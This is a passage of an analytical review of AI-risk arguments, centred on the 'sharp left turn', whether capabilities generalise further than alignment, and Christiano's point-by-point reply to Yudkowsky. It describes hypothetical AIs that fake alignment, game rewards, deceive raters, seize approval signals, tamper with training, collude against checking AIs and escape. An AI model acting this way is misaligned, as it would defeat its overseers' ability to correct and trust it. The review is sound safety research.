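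Of the three meanings of "core", the causal one fits "upstream" best. In Soares's account, the turn ruins the developers' ability to direct the AI and breaks the restraints that kept it corrigible. The logical connection is close to trivial, because "alignment does not generalise" nearly restates the claim that developers cannot direct the AI in new situations. Soares rejects the remedial claim, since he says a solution would not be sufficient.

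He also doesn't think the problem is extraordinarily hard, and says the belief that he does is one of his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He describes it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. It may be somewhat trickier than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people have more introspective access to a working mind.

Soares does think that people probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with AGIs. This is close to item 3, which Yudkowsky considers the source of practically all the lethality, but Soares writes that this alone would not undermine his hope. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts. So even two people who worked together at MIRI emphasize different reasons for pessimism.

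### What would remain if alignment generalised

To apply the removal test, suppose that whatever goals and restraints an AI has in training carry over to new situations as reliably as its skills do. This assumption removes only the difficulty in items 21 and 22, and training may still have given the AI the wrong goals. If we instead assumed that what the developers intended carried over, we would already be assuming an answer to several other items.

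If the training signal rewarded the right thing, items 10 to 16 would lose most of their force. Developers could train an AI in safe conditions and rely on it in dangerous ones, and a sudden jump in ability would not break its alignment. OpenMind's shutdown training would keep working, so item 23 would no longer be a reason to expect disaster, even if nobody found the formula that MIRI looked for.

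With good generalisation, the corrigible route in item 24 would become workable. The other route, building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, might still fail. Yudkowsky objects that human values are too weird and complicated to teach on the first try, and good generalisation does not make them simpler.

Item 17 would survive in part. An AI that was aligned in training would stay aligned, but developers would still have no general way to check that it was aligned in the first place. An AI that had only pretended to be aligned would remain misaligned.

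Items 18 to 20 would remain problems even if an AI's goals carried over perfectly to new situations, because the AI would pursue a flawed signal more faithfully. Perfect inner alignment does not solve them for the same reason. For example, suppose an AI learns from human approval, and the raters approve of confident reports whether or not they are true. If its goals carried over perfectly, the AI would seek approval in every new situation, including those where it could get more by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the approval button.

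*Threat Model Literature Review*, which compares accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, puts several under a joint heading of goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In specification gaming, it does what scores well instead of what its developers wanted. For example, an AI trained to make money might illegally manipulate a market, and one trained to produce compelling results might falsify data. The imagined solution would prevent goal misgeneralisation but not specification gaming.

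The review also summarises an account by Richard Ngo, in which training reinforces honesty and obedience, but also cheats that work, such as sounding persuasive. If everything training reinforced generalised equally well, the cheats would generalise along with the honesty.

A faulty signal would also bring back some of the items that good generalisation had removed. A weak AI cannot seize the approval button, so it may have to earn approval by doing what people want. The flaw then stays hidden until the AI is strong enough to exploit it, which is the kind of late problem that items 12 to 14 describe. Developers would see good behaviour in training followed by betrayal, just as they would after a sharp left turn, and this may be one reason people take the two for a single problem. But the AI would betray them here because a bad goal carried over from training, whereas a sharp left turn leads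 to betrayal because good behaviour fails to carry over.

| Items | If the training signal is sound | If it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 8, 9 | Still true, but less worrying | Keep their force |
| 4–7 | Keep their force | Keep their force |
| 10–15 | Lose most of their force | Return in part |
| 16 | Loses its force | The AI pursues the faulty target |
| 17 | Survives in part | Survives in part |
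| 18–20 | Solved by assumption | Keep their force |
| 21, 22 | Solved by assumption | Solved by assumption |
| 23 | Loses its force | Returns if the shutdown training was faulty |
| 24 | The corrigible route opens | Both routes may stay closed |
| 25–36 | Mostly still true, but less worrying | Keep their force |

A perfect training signal would not solve the generalisation problem either. Soares discusses this in an imagined dialogue with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, whose view he warns he may have summarised poorly. The imagined Hebbar suggests that developers with the "One True Objective Function" could train an AI until it was both capable and aligned, because each training step would teach it a little about what to want as well as how to get it. Soares replies that this assumes all of the AI's cognitive gains come from training. If many come from elsewhere, as many human gains came from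 culture, the AI can gain abilities without any matching correction to its goals. So completely solving either problem could leave the other unsolved.

The items on transparency are less clear-cut, because Soares thinks the turn would make those problems worse. A tool that decoded an AI's thoughts might fail once the AI invented new concepts, just as a tool that decoded what a monkey sees would not reveal what a mathematician is thinking about topology. But the turn does not create the problem in item 25. In 2022, Yudkowsky was already describing networks that nobody could read, and none of them had mastered physics or bioengineering. Even an AI whose goals generalised perfectly could have goals that nobody knew how to read.

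Items 4 to 7 would apply even with a sound signal. If one laboratory learned how to make alignment generalise, others could still build AGI without the method, though the first laboratory would have a powerful AI that it could trust to stop them. Soares accepts that mastering the technical problems well enough might in principle substitute for solving the political ones. He thinks an alliance of AGI developers would relieve much of the time pressure but would not solve the technical problem.

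The race would be less frightening if every AI's alignment generalised well, not just that of AIs trained with one laboratory's technique, because careless developers would benefit too. Soares considers a related hope in a dialogue with an imagined version of the researcher Evan Hubinger. The imagined Hubinger proposes finding a training method that produces capable and aligned AIs, then publishing it, since nobody would deliberately misalign their own AI. Soares objects that this adds two steps to a problem nobody has solved. The method would have to guarantee alignment, not just make it possible, and developers would then have to popularise it. Even if alignment always generalised, a competitor could train an AI on a faulty signal, or never train it to accept shutdown, and its bad goals would generalise as reliably as good ones.

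The danger of the sharp left turn itself depends partly on item 4, the claim that people cannot coordinate to avoid AGI. Vika and colleagues cite this item to support their claim that humans cannot intervene. If everyone could agree to stop when an AI showed signs of a sharp left turn, they might have time to study it. The race to build AGI therefore makes the turn more dangerous, and solving the generalisation problem would not end the race.

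## Do capabilities really generalise further than alignment?

The sharp left turn could be the source of other problems on the list only if capabilities generalise further than alignment. In item 21, Yudkowsky says that this happens "once capabilities start to generalize far". A chatbot that stays polite while getting its chemistry wrong is therefore not a counterexample, because its chemistry skills have not generalised far.

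"Alignment generalises" can mean that an AI will know what people want in a new situation, or that it will act on that knowledge. Much of the disagreement is about whether knowing will lead to acting.

### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes through its own offspring or its relatives'. Soares points out that our ape ancestors could not have aimed at this, because they could not think about it. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings that was enough to spread their genes.

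Their descendants became able to do things that selection had never tested. Soares points out that humans could land on the moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. Humans also became able to understand fitness and work out how to maximise it, but they did not start wanting to. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who took away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate their fitness by hand. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes adds that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

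In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the score that training maximises, and life in prehistoric Africa to the training situations. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay from the company Goodfire AI, uses two old adaptations to show why skills might survive a change of surroundings when goals do not. Humans correct the adaptations that get in the way of what they already want. A burst of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hurts them in a maths exam, so people try to stay calm because they want to pass. Contraception has made the sex drive less effective at producing children, but few people regard that as a fault in themselves that needs fixing.

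Soares also uses the analogy to argue that the change will be sharp. Humans with machines far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and these measures rose steeply with the arrival of this one species. He lists some common replies, such as that natural selection does not optimise very intelligently or that culture was responsible for most of the gains, but he does not answer them in the post.

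Human evolution is only one case, so it can show that selection may produce skills that generalise and goals that don't, but not how often this happens. Byrnes accepts it as an existence proof, but thinks learning algorithms vary too much for anyone to predict one's detailed behaviour from another's.

### Have humans really abandoned fitness?

Some people doubt that the human case went badly. Byrnes summarises arguments by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that natural selection did rather well. Most countries have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady, but most people still want children, humanity has not died out, and its descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes also discusses a post by Kaj Sotala that could support the claim that the innate drives still work, because people still like sweet food and sex.

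Byrnes avoids arguments about what evolution "wanted" by imagining a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and does want people to have high fitness. She installs an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar, tests her design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. They are exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen, using a curiosity she meant for the local hills, and some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky.

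Byrnes thinks there is no fact about whether Ev should be pleased. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might not mind, or she might regard it as a catastrophe, and she would have built the same humans either way. But she would certainly be surprised, and he thinks AI developers might be surprised in the same way.

The optimists have a point, because an AI that drifted from its intended goal about as far as humans have drifted from fitness might meet Yudkowsky's low bar for success. But humans are still changing their surroundings. Byrnes notes that ice cream, social media and fentanyl all satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in the environment where those drives evolved. This has mostly not happened to the social drives behind love and friendship, because technology is not yet good at imitating people, but he worries that virtual friends will change that.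 Present birth rates therefore show only how far humans have drifted with present technology, and an AI that could invent its own technology might drift much further.

### Pope on culture

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap has an explanation that does not apply to AI. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but what they learn disappears when they die. Only their genes reach the next generation, and selection changes genes slowly. Humans can also use culture to pass on part of what they have learned.

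Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, making about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one, and that culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns. These inputs are guesses, but if the answer were a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster. So even if human brains improved smoothly, with no sudden gain in general intelligence, human achievements would still have accelerated sharply once learning could accumulate.

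AI developers have no similar body of wasted learning to put to use. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of models that each learn a great deal and then deleting them all after one small change to the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final training run.

To repeat the human leap, he writes, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing about fuel tanks from its accidents.

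Pope separately objects to the part of the analogy about goals. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are different training runs of the same system. Each person learns from birth, from the rewards and sensations of their own surroundings, so a child who grows up with ice cream learns to like ice cream. Nobody alive today learned in prehistoric Africa before encountering modern life, so contraception does not show what happens when a system trained in one environment meets a new one.

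This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence about an AI that stops learning when training ends. It is weaker for an AI that keeps learning during use, because its new surroundings would continue to train it, much as a city trains a child. Byrnes has this second kind of AI in mind in his story about Ev.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope goes too far in concluding that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz replies that most arguments from past cases would fail the same standard, since people often understand how the past case worked and know that the new one works differently. He adds that the car company would be worth studying if it had come to dominate the market and build the world's most functional cars. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response defends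 the car company example, saying it was meant to describe two situations that look alike but have completely different causes.

A commenter on Pope's post accepts that culture may explain one jump in human ability, the arrival of behaviourally modern humans, but asks why another followed once enough of those humans came together. If such jumps keep happening for different reasons, something about intelligence itself may be causing them. Two jumps in one species are weak evidence for that, but they make it harder to treat the rise in human ability as a single accident.

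Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast for reasons that don't depend on the analogy. AIs might do AI research, or they might gather new training data for themselves, for example by running biology experiments. He expects alignment methods to keep working if AIs do AI research. To support this, he pairs each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent capability advances, and he expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict catastrophically. For example, training models on human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Giving a model a store of documents to consult might upset some settings, but ordinary engineering could fix that.

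He makes an exception for tools that depend on a network's internal structure, because these tools may not work on a new type of network. He is also more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because data affect a model's values more than its architecture does.

Pope's 88 pairs are a forecast, although he suggests that people test randomly chosen pairs. Most of the advances on his list are also modest. For example, storing numbers more compactly and sharing information between chips more efficiently let developers train the same kind of model more cheaply. Soares expects alignment to fail when an AI can suddenly master new fields, so even perfect results on all 88 pairs would be weak evidence about his prediction.

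### Breeding as a better comparison

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is, because developers, unlike natural selection, can look at what they have made and change the training. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these humans carefully continued the breeding programme, he finds it plausible that the programme would break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

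This changes when alignment is expected to fail more than why, since Christiano still imagines a level of ability at which breeding for friendliness fails. But if friendliness lasted until well past human ability, people would have very capable friendly AIs to help with the next step. Soares instead expects alignment to fail at about the point where AI becomes dangerous, though he does grant that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did.

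Breeding also has a weakness that Christiano does not discuss there. Breeders select animals for what they can observe. A dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is home will seem obedient to the owner, and its puppies may inherit the tendency to obey only when watched.

Christiano accepts part of the asymmetry. He agrees that AIs learn an accurate model of their surroundings more robustly than a habit such as generally being nice. Even if an AI imitates training data in which someone wrote down what they would do if they were trying to be nice, it is more likely to end up predicting the physical process that produced the data than to absorb niceness. That process includes the writer's mistakes, so the AI would copy them too, as in item 20.

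### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of item 21. He starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers behind one such method conjectured that the reward model usually generalises better than the chatbot. Millidge thinks this is true quite widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

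He points out that a reward model is often just a small component on top of a large language model, and that developers get good results without putting much effort into it. Many results in computer science show that checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Young children know when things are not going how they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. And an AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad, but caution alone won't enable it to build a bridge if it is unsure how.

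Byrnes illustrates the same idea by saying that he does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can have opinions about things nobody can yet do, so an AI that learned those opinions could apply them to abilities far beyond its teachers'.

Millidge's argument works best against the worry that AIs will not understand human values as they become more capable. Language models learn about values from a vast amount of human discussion, and he thinks their ethical judgments are already not obviously worse than people's. But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares expects a powerful AI to be confused about what humans like, so good answers to moral questions should not have reassured OpenMind.

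The reward model can be small because the large model underneath has already extracted the meaning of the text. Its small size suggests that a trained network contains an easily found representation of something close to human approval. This is narrower than Millidge's conclusion, because it does not show that a powerful planner will adopt what is represented as a goal. Millidge acknowledges that he does not completely understand how developers would instil values in an agent that partly plans and partly acts on learned habits.

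He also warns that an AI trained directly against the reward model without any restraint may find cases where the reward model is wrong, especially when the AI is much more powerful than the reward model, which he says is typical of current systems. A teacher who judges essays very well may still give top marks to a pupil who has discovered that she never checks quotations. Christiano has the same worry. He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, but he doubts that we would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise any fixed physical reward signal as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about methods in which the judge becomes smarter alongside the AI.

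Millidge compares a judge and an actor facing the same situations, but in the cases that worry pessimists, the actor chooses the situations. Judging may therefore generalise better than doing in ordinary cases and still fail in the cases that a capable AI seeks out.

### The pessimist case without evolution

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes most of the argument for item 21 without relying on human history. It starts from the fact that training environments are never quite what developers think they are, because labels contain errors, software has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Developers still get capable models, because almost any task rewards being smart. If they accidentally replaced a set of weather data with the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be worse at weather but would still know more than when it started. Learning to cheat its examiner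 would also make a model more cunning.

Good values are a much smaller target. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, and a well-meaning AI might then score worse than a flatterer because it would sometimes tell the raters things they did not want to hear. It might also waste effort considering whether solving ten million calculus problems in a row was worthwhile. Training would favour an AI with some odder goal that kept it focused on the calculus. In both examples, the developers select the wrong goal during training, before the AI meets any new situation.

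The essay's other argument applies item 21's contrast between beliefs and goals to an AI that checks its own work. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2. When it uses the rule to design a suspension bridge, its calculations will contradict each other or the simulated bridge will behave badly. The model can trace the error and stop trusting the rule. Now suppose it has learned to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices these values, it may or may not want to change them, but it will decide using the values it already has.

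Millidge means feedback from a judge that developers supply and keep using, whereas this essay is about what happens to a flaw after the developers' supervision has ended or the AI has got around it. The essay concedes that an AI could go on correcting its values if it wanted to have the values its developers intended. But the developers would have to instil that wish accurately enough for it to dominate the AI's other wishes, which is a version of the original problem. The crux is how accurate the wish has to be. A rough wish to be good might be enough to get an AI to ask for help with the rest, or it might lead the AI to a similar but different goal that it then protects.

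The contrast between skills and values is also less sharp than the bridge example suggests. Badly designed bridges fall down quickly, but feedback in economics, military strategy and moral philosophy is slow or missing, and people hold wrong beliefs in those fields for generations. Byrnes has heard that early reasoning models, which developers trained on problems with checkable answers, improved at new problems in science and maths but got slightly worse at poetry, though he is not sure what to make of this. If the report is right, capabilities generalise well to tasks where the world or logic exposes mistakes, and the pessimist argument is strongest there. Those tasks include most of engineering and biology, which an AI would need in order to be dangerous.

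### How much an AI works out by itself

Byrnes thinks each camp is right about a different kind of AI. He divides progress in science and technology into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on top of those. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data, because they can have ideas, notice which ones make sense, and build on them.

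AlphaZero can do something similar because it has a perfect simulator that determines who won a game. An AI that proves theorems can use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. No such program exists for running a business, but people can still tell to some extent whether a plan is coherent, and they get better at this with practice. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. He thinks Pope explains how ideas spread between people but leaves out selection and accumulation, which took human knowledge so far beyond its starting point.

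Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how much progress depends on new data. Pope expects AIs to need new experiments before they can become competent in a new field, which would limit how fast they could improve. Byrnes thinks experiments feed discovery, but discernment drives and directs it. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements, and some discoveries need no new measurements because the data have already been published but badly analysed.

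Byrnes understands the sharp left turn as what happens when an AI can generate, select and accumulate ideas without help. Each discovery would give the AI options that its training had not covered. Its skills would still work in these new situations because a method for finding out what works can be used on anything, as the scientific method was applied to physics in the seventeenth century and is applied to biotechnology now. Nothing comparable checks whether the AI's motives still lead to what its developers wanted.

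When people are involved at every step, though, they can say what they think of each discovery they make with the AI, so their preferences keep up with its options. Byrnes suspects that many optimists have this arrangement in mind, because it is how people use language models. He thinks it describes current use well but is a bad guide to the future, since he expects people to eventually build AIs that can do the whole loop alone. In 2025, he judged that no publicly available model did this to any significant degree.

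This affects the popular plan of having AIs do most alignment research. Byrnes expects modest gains from AI tools, perhaps 50%, while people supply the judgement. He does not expect a tenfold gain until AIs can supply the judgement themselves, and by then the dangerous transition will already have happened, so the plan's main benefit would come too late.

Other hopes do not depend on keeping people in the loop. An AI's good motives might last while it worked out new ideas, particularly if it applied its abilities only to the technical problem at hand. Byrnes regards this as neither safe by default nor doomed, and wants to know more about how such an AI would learn before he decides. Developers might also succeed where Ev failed by making the intended goal explicit in the AI's mind, since they can inspect and supervise the AI. Byrnes thinks this has some chance of working, but nobody has seen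 whether a goal fixed by developers would survive an endless series of new ideas.

One commenter on Byrnes's review thinks Byrnes underrates how much better developers can specify what they want than Ev could. Ev gave humans a few crude desires, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, thousands of philosophy books and the decisions of judges. Another observes that concepts generalise further than sensations. A genome can hold little information, so it has to tie reward to simple signals such as a sweet taste, which are easy to satisfy in unintended ways. An AI's goals might generalise better if they consisted of concepts, as thoughtful people's principles generalise better than their appetites.

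This second comment identifies a real difference between Ev's position and a developer's. The difference would be most reassuring if developers could confirm that a particular concept controlled an AI's behaviour. Training with raters and automatic scores is closer to instilling a taste for sugar, because it rewards whatever produces the score.

### One claim or several?

Vika and colleagues at DeepMind divided the sharp left turn into three claims. The first is that capabilities will generalise far, and Pope mainly attacks the version in which this happens suddenly. The second, which Millidge attacks, is that alignment methods will then fail. The third is that people won't be able to respond. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the third because they expect alignment to fail slowly enough for people to respond.

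The whole scenario requires all three claims, so it is less likely than any one of them unless they are always true or false together. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, if the first claim has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34%. If each of those chances were 95%, the chance of all three would be about 86%.

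The claim about alignment methods covers two problems. An AI's goals could change, or it could keep exactly the same goal and stop doing what people want, because what they wanted was never the best way of achieving that goal. Ev's humans, for example, still had their taste for sugar when they invented ice cream. One hope is to find an AI with good goals before the turn and rely on instrumental convergence to make it protect them, but this would help only with the first problem.

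The proposed core is therefore a combination of conditions, like the ice and the missing harness in the roofer's fall. Developers could keep people involved in each discovery, which would limit how far an AI's capabilities spread on their own. They could also look for ways to train goals that last. Governments could try to slow AI development to give people time to respond. These are separate projects, and success at any one might prevent the sharp left turn even if the other two made no progress.

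### What experiments can show

By 2022, researchers had produced small examples of item 21, in which agents kept their skills in a new setting but did not pursue the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dealt skilfully with the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

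The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce this kind of failure, so the argument no longer depends on evolution to show that it is possible. It doesn't show that the failure is typical, because the researchers designed the levels so that "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, and nothing in training distinguished the goal they intended from the other. Putting the coin in other places during training made the failure less common. Developers can use that remedy when they know which coincidence to remove, but item 10 is about situations where they may not know.

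Tests on language models have given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI could make it better behaved. This training took place during midtraining, the stage between a model's first training on a huge body of text and the later training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two behaved differently in tests that resembled the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar. In realistic chats and tasks where the models acted as agents, their alignment scores were not substantially different. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

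Alignment seems to generalise further when developers reward good behaviour directly. Models that received reinforcement learning for beneficial behaviour in realistic settings, including health, also did better on alignment tests unrelated to health. They showed less deception and less *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. They were also harder to push back into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful further training, although it is not yet clear what caused these improvements. How far alignment generalises therefore depends a lot on how developers train it, and the failure of one method is weak evidence about the others.

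None of these results on language models directly shows whether capabilities generalise *further* than alignment. To find out, researchers would have to test a model's skills and its good behaviour under the same change of circumstances and compare how much each declines. OpenAI's midtraining study measured how the effect on alignment faded with distance, but a fair comparison would also require measuring how quickly a skill fades when a model learns it from a similar set of documents. The two losses also have no common unit. If a model keeps 80% of its score on both maths problems and honesty questions, the loss of honesty might still matter far more.

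Developers publish new alignment tests with each model, which allows comparisons between successive models. If bad behaviour became more common as models became more capable, that would be evidence that capabilities and alignment were gradually diverging, while steady improvement would be evidence against it. Either trend would need careful interpretation, because developers change their training methods between models and a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

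A trend of this kind is much weaker evidence about a sudden break. Nobody could tell from how water expands between 20 and 90 degrees that it boils at 100. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum explains that the sharp left turn is a claim about how certain systems would work, not just an observation that capabilities have generalised more than alignment so far. Soares expects measures of alignment to improve before the turn, so such improvement would fit both his view and the view that alignment is going well.

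*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people could still understand the work of the models of its time by reading it directly, though the records were sometimes long enough that help from another model was useful. A developer who can read what a model did can notice a mistake and correct it. Item 21 is about what happens to alignment when developers can no longer do this, so good behaviour under this kind of supervision leaves the difficult case largely untested.

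Soares admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. But he says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind about the sharp left turn, as might AIs passing certain capability thresholds without one. He hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. If he and others named them beforehand, a model that passed one with its alignment intact would count as evidence against his view.

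## Which items do the point-by-point replies accept, and which do they reject?

Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022 as a partial response to the list. It contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them. His numbering does not follow Yudkowsky's, so below, "item" numbers refer to Yudkowsky's list and "disagreement" numbers refer to Christiano's.

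Christiano agrees about much of the danger. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with some destructive technology. There may be no warning that convinces everyone before the systems are already dangerous. He thinks people might well respond badly even if they agreed about the risk. In 2019 he was about 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He also thinks AI will probably transform the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months, of first having a large impact.

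He accepts several technical items too. He doubts that any physical reward signal would be safe to maximise without limit, which is close to items 18 and 19. He also agrees with item 16 that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. He adds that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all score well in training, because each needs to score well to keep its influence.

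Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom but accepts many of the reasons for it. In several of his disagreements, he splits one of Yudkowsky's claims into two and accepts only one of them.

### Claims that come apart

In disagreement 1, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can already test whether they are making progress, using toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding networks, and unanswered theoretical questions.

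An engineer whose bridges fall down has to fix the design, but AI developers lack that pressure to solve alignment because they can probably build valuable products without doing so. Christiano therefore thinks that having only one try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

One commenter on his post suggests a position in between. Learning everything possible from safe experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and others could still appear once AIs were dangerous. How bad this would be depends on how often unforeseen problems arise and how long people would have to rely on dangerous AIs before automated researchers solved alignment.

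Yudkowsky's own position seems closer to this than to the one Christiano rejects. In a later comment, he says he does not expect anyone to solve alignment on paper, and that finding the answer is "impossibly hard" even with some safe tries on weaker systems. He wants humanity to back off and augment human intelligence before continuing. If people can learn something from safe experiments, the two men still disagree about whether people can learn enough, which is much harder to settle by argument.

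Christiano makes a similar separation in disagreement 9. Yudkowsky argues in items 10 and 12 that good behaviour has to survive a drastic shift from low to high intelligence. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. A 2026 reappraisal of the list illustrates this with GPT models. The alignment techniques used on GPT-3 didn't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to get from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model.

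But small steps can cross a dangerous threshold. A commenter on the 2026 reappraisal imagines several generations of a model that seem fairly harmless, followed by one that is only slightly more capable but cheats on its tests, tampers with future training runs and escapes. Disagreement 9 is therefore a better answer to item 12 than to item 3. It also doesn't answer item 14, because developers can't train an AI on a real opportunity to overpower them, however gradually that opportunity arrives.

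### Deception, failed techniques and checking

Yudkowsky suggests in item 13 that many problems will stay hidden behind deception. Christiano thinks this has little effect on the overall chance of success, because researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies and the later problems don't matter, and if they succeed, they can then study them.

To see his point, suppose researchers have a 60% chance of solving deception and then a 50% chance of solving everything else. Their chance of success is 30%, whether or not they could see the later problems from the beginning. But this assumes that discovering those problems late doesn't reduce the 50%. If they solve deception a week before somebody builds an AI that can kill everyone, they will have almost no time for anything else. Disagreement 16 therefore depends on AI improving gradually enough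 to leave time between problems. The 2026 reappraisal also accuses Christiano of misreading item 13, since Yudkowsky had already accepted that developers could try to produce late problems early.

In disagreement 13, Christiano argues that one failed technique doesn't show that a whole project is hopeless. Yudkowsky often shows that one way of carrying out a project would fail, such as training a model against a detector of bad thoughts (item 27), but Christiano points out that future researchers get to choose the details. To rule out the project, a critic would need to consider its best existing versions and ask whether the objections would still be hard to overcome after people had learned more. He thinks Yudkowsky is appropriately open-minded about the tricks that future AIs might discover, but gives future humans much less credit.

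In disagreement 11, he similarly argues that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

This argument is a good reason for Yudkowsky to be less confident but a weak reason for optimism. No number of failures can prove that every version of a technique will fail, so the same argument could justify continuing a hopeless research programme forever. Before the first critical try, researchers also have to recognise a version that works. Christiano does not claim otherwise, and says people mostly don't know how hard the problem is.

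In disagreement 19, Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check a plan powerful enough to save the world (item 30). He expects alignment research to be among an AI's most valuable contributions, and thinks research is much easier to check than to produce.

A researcher more sympathetic to MIRI's approach critically reviewed Christiano's reply for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022. The reviewer agrees that checking is easier and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge this, but doubts that checking can be made foolproof. One hope is to divide an AI's work into pieces so small that it has little room to fool the person judging each one. This works for formal proofs, where people can check every step separately. But an informal argument may require a reader to learn a new way of thinking before any of the steps make sense, and nobody can learn that from one small piece. The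 AI might also attack the computer it runs on instead of the judge.

### Two steps in the argument about cooperation

In item 35, Yudkowsky says that sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably act as a single agent even when people try to set them against each other. Christiano thinks the argument against using AIs to check other AIs depends on two claims: that the AIs would be inclined to cooperate against people, and that the activities developers can observe and train for would fail as safeguards. He accuses Yudkowsky of jumping between these claims as though either were enough.

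For example, developers could search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. It wouldn't have to care about people or have any reason to help them. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network to improve its training score, would favour networks good at finding objections. Christiano says he may have misunderstood item 35, which may be a reply to weaker proposals.

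The reviewer answers that an AI could compete honestly almost all the time and then, at one critical moment, persuade someone to let a dangerous AI out of its box. Gradient descent might correct this immediately, but too late. This is a good objection, but it only applies items 3 and 14 to a new case. If failures were recoverable, developers could retrain the AI and continue.

Christiano also doubts that early AIs will cooperate by reading one another's code, because he expects the code to be so messy that they can understand it only by the methods people use. The reviewer replies that people's failure to understand AIs does not mean AIs will also fail. Both could be right about different periods, and Christiano objects that Yudkowsky assumes things that may matter in the long run will matter early.

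### Do the optimistic arguments share a premise?

Christiano writes in disagreement 21 that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that any one of them might be enough. Most of the hopes he mentions, including easy checking and training AIs to imitate human thought, are not part of his central plans. He also thinks humans trying to solve alignment are more certain to exist than AIs trying to cause trouble, because such AIs exist only if humans have already failed at significant parts of alignment.

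Several hopes are less reassuring if they tend to fail together. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 67%. Now suppose that all five require AI to improve gradually, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that each then has an independent 40% chance of working. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a premise shared by the optimistic arguments matters as much as a core difficulty behind the pessimistic ones.

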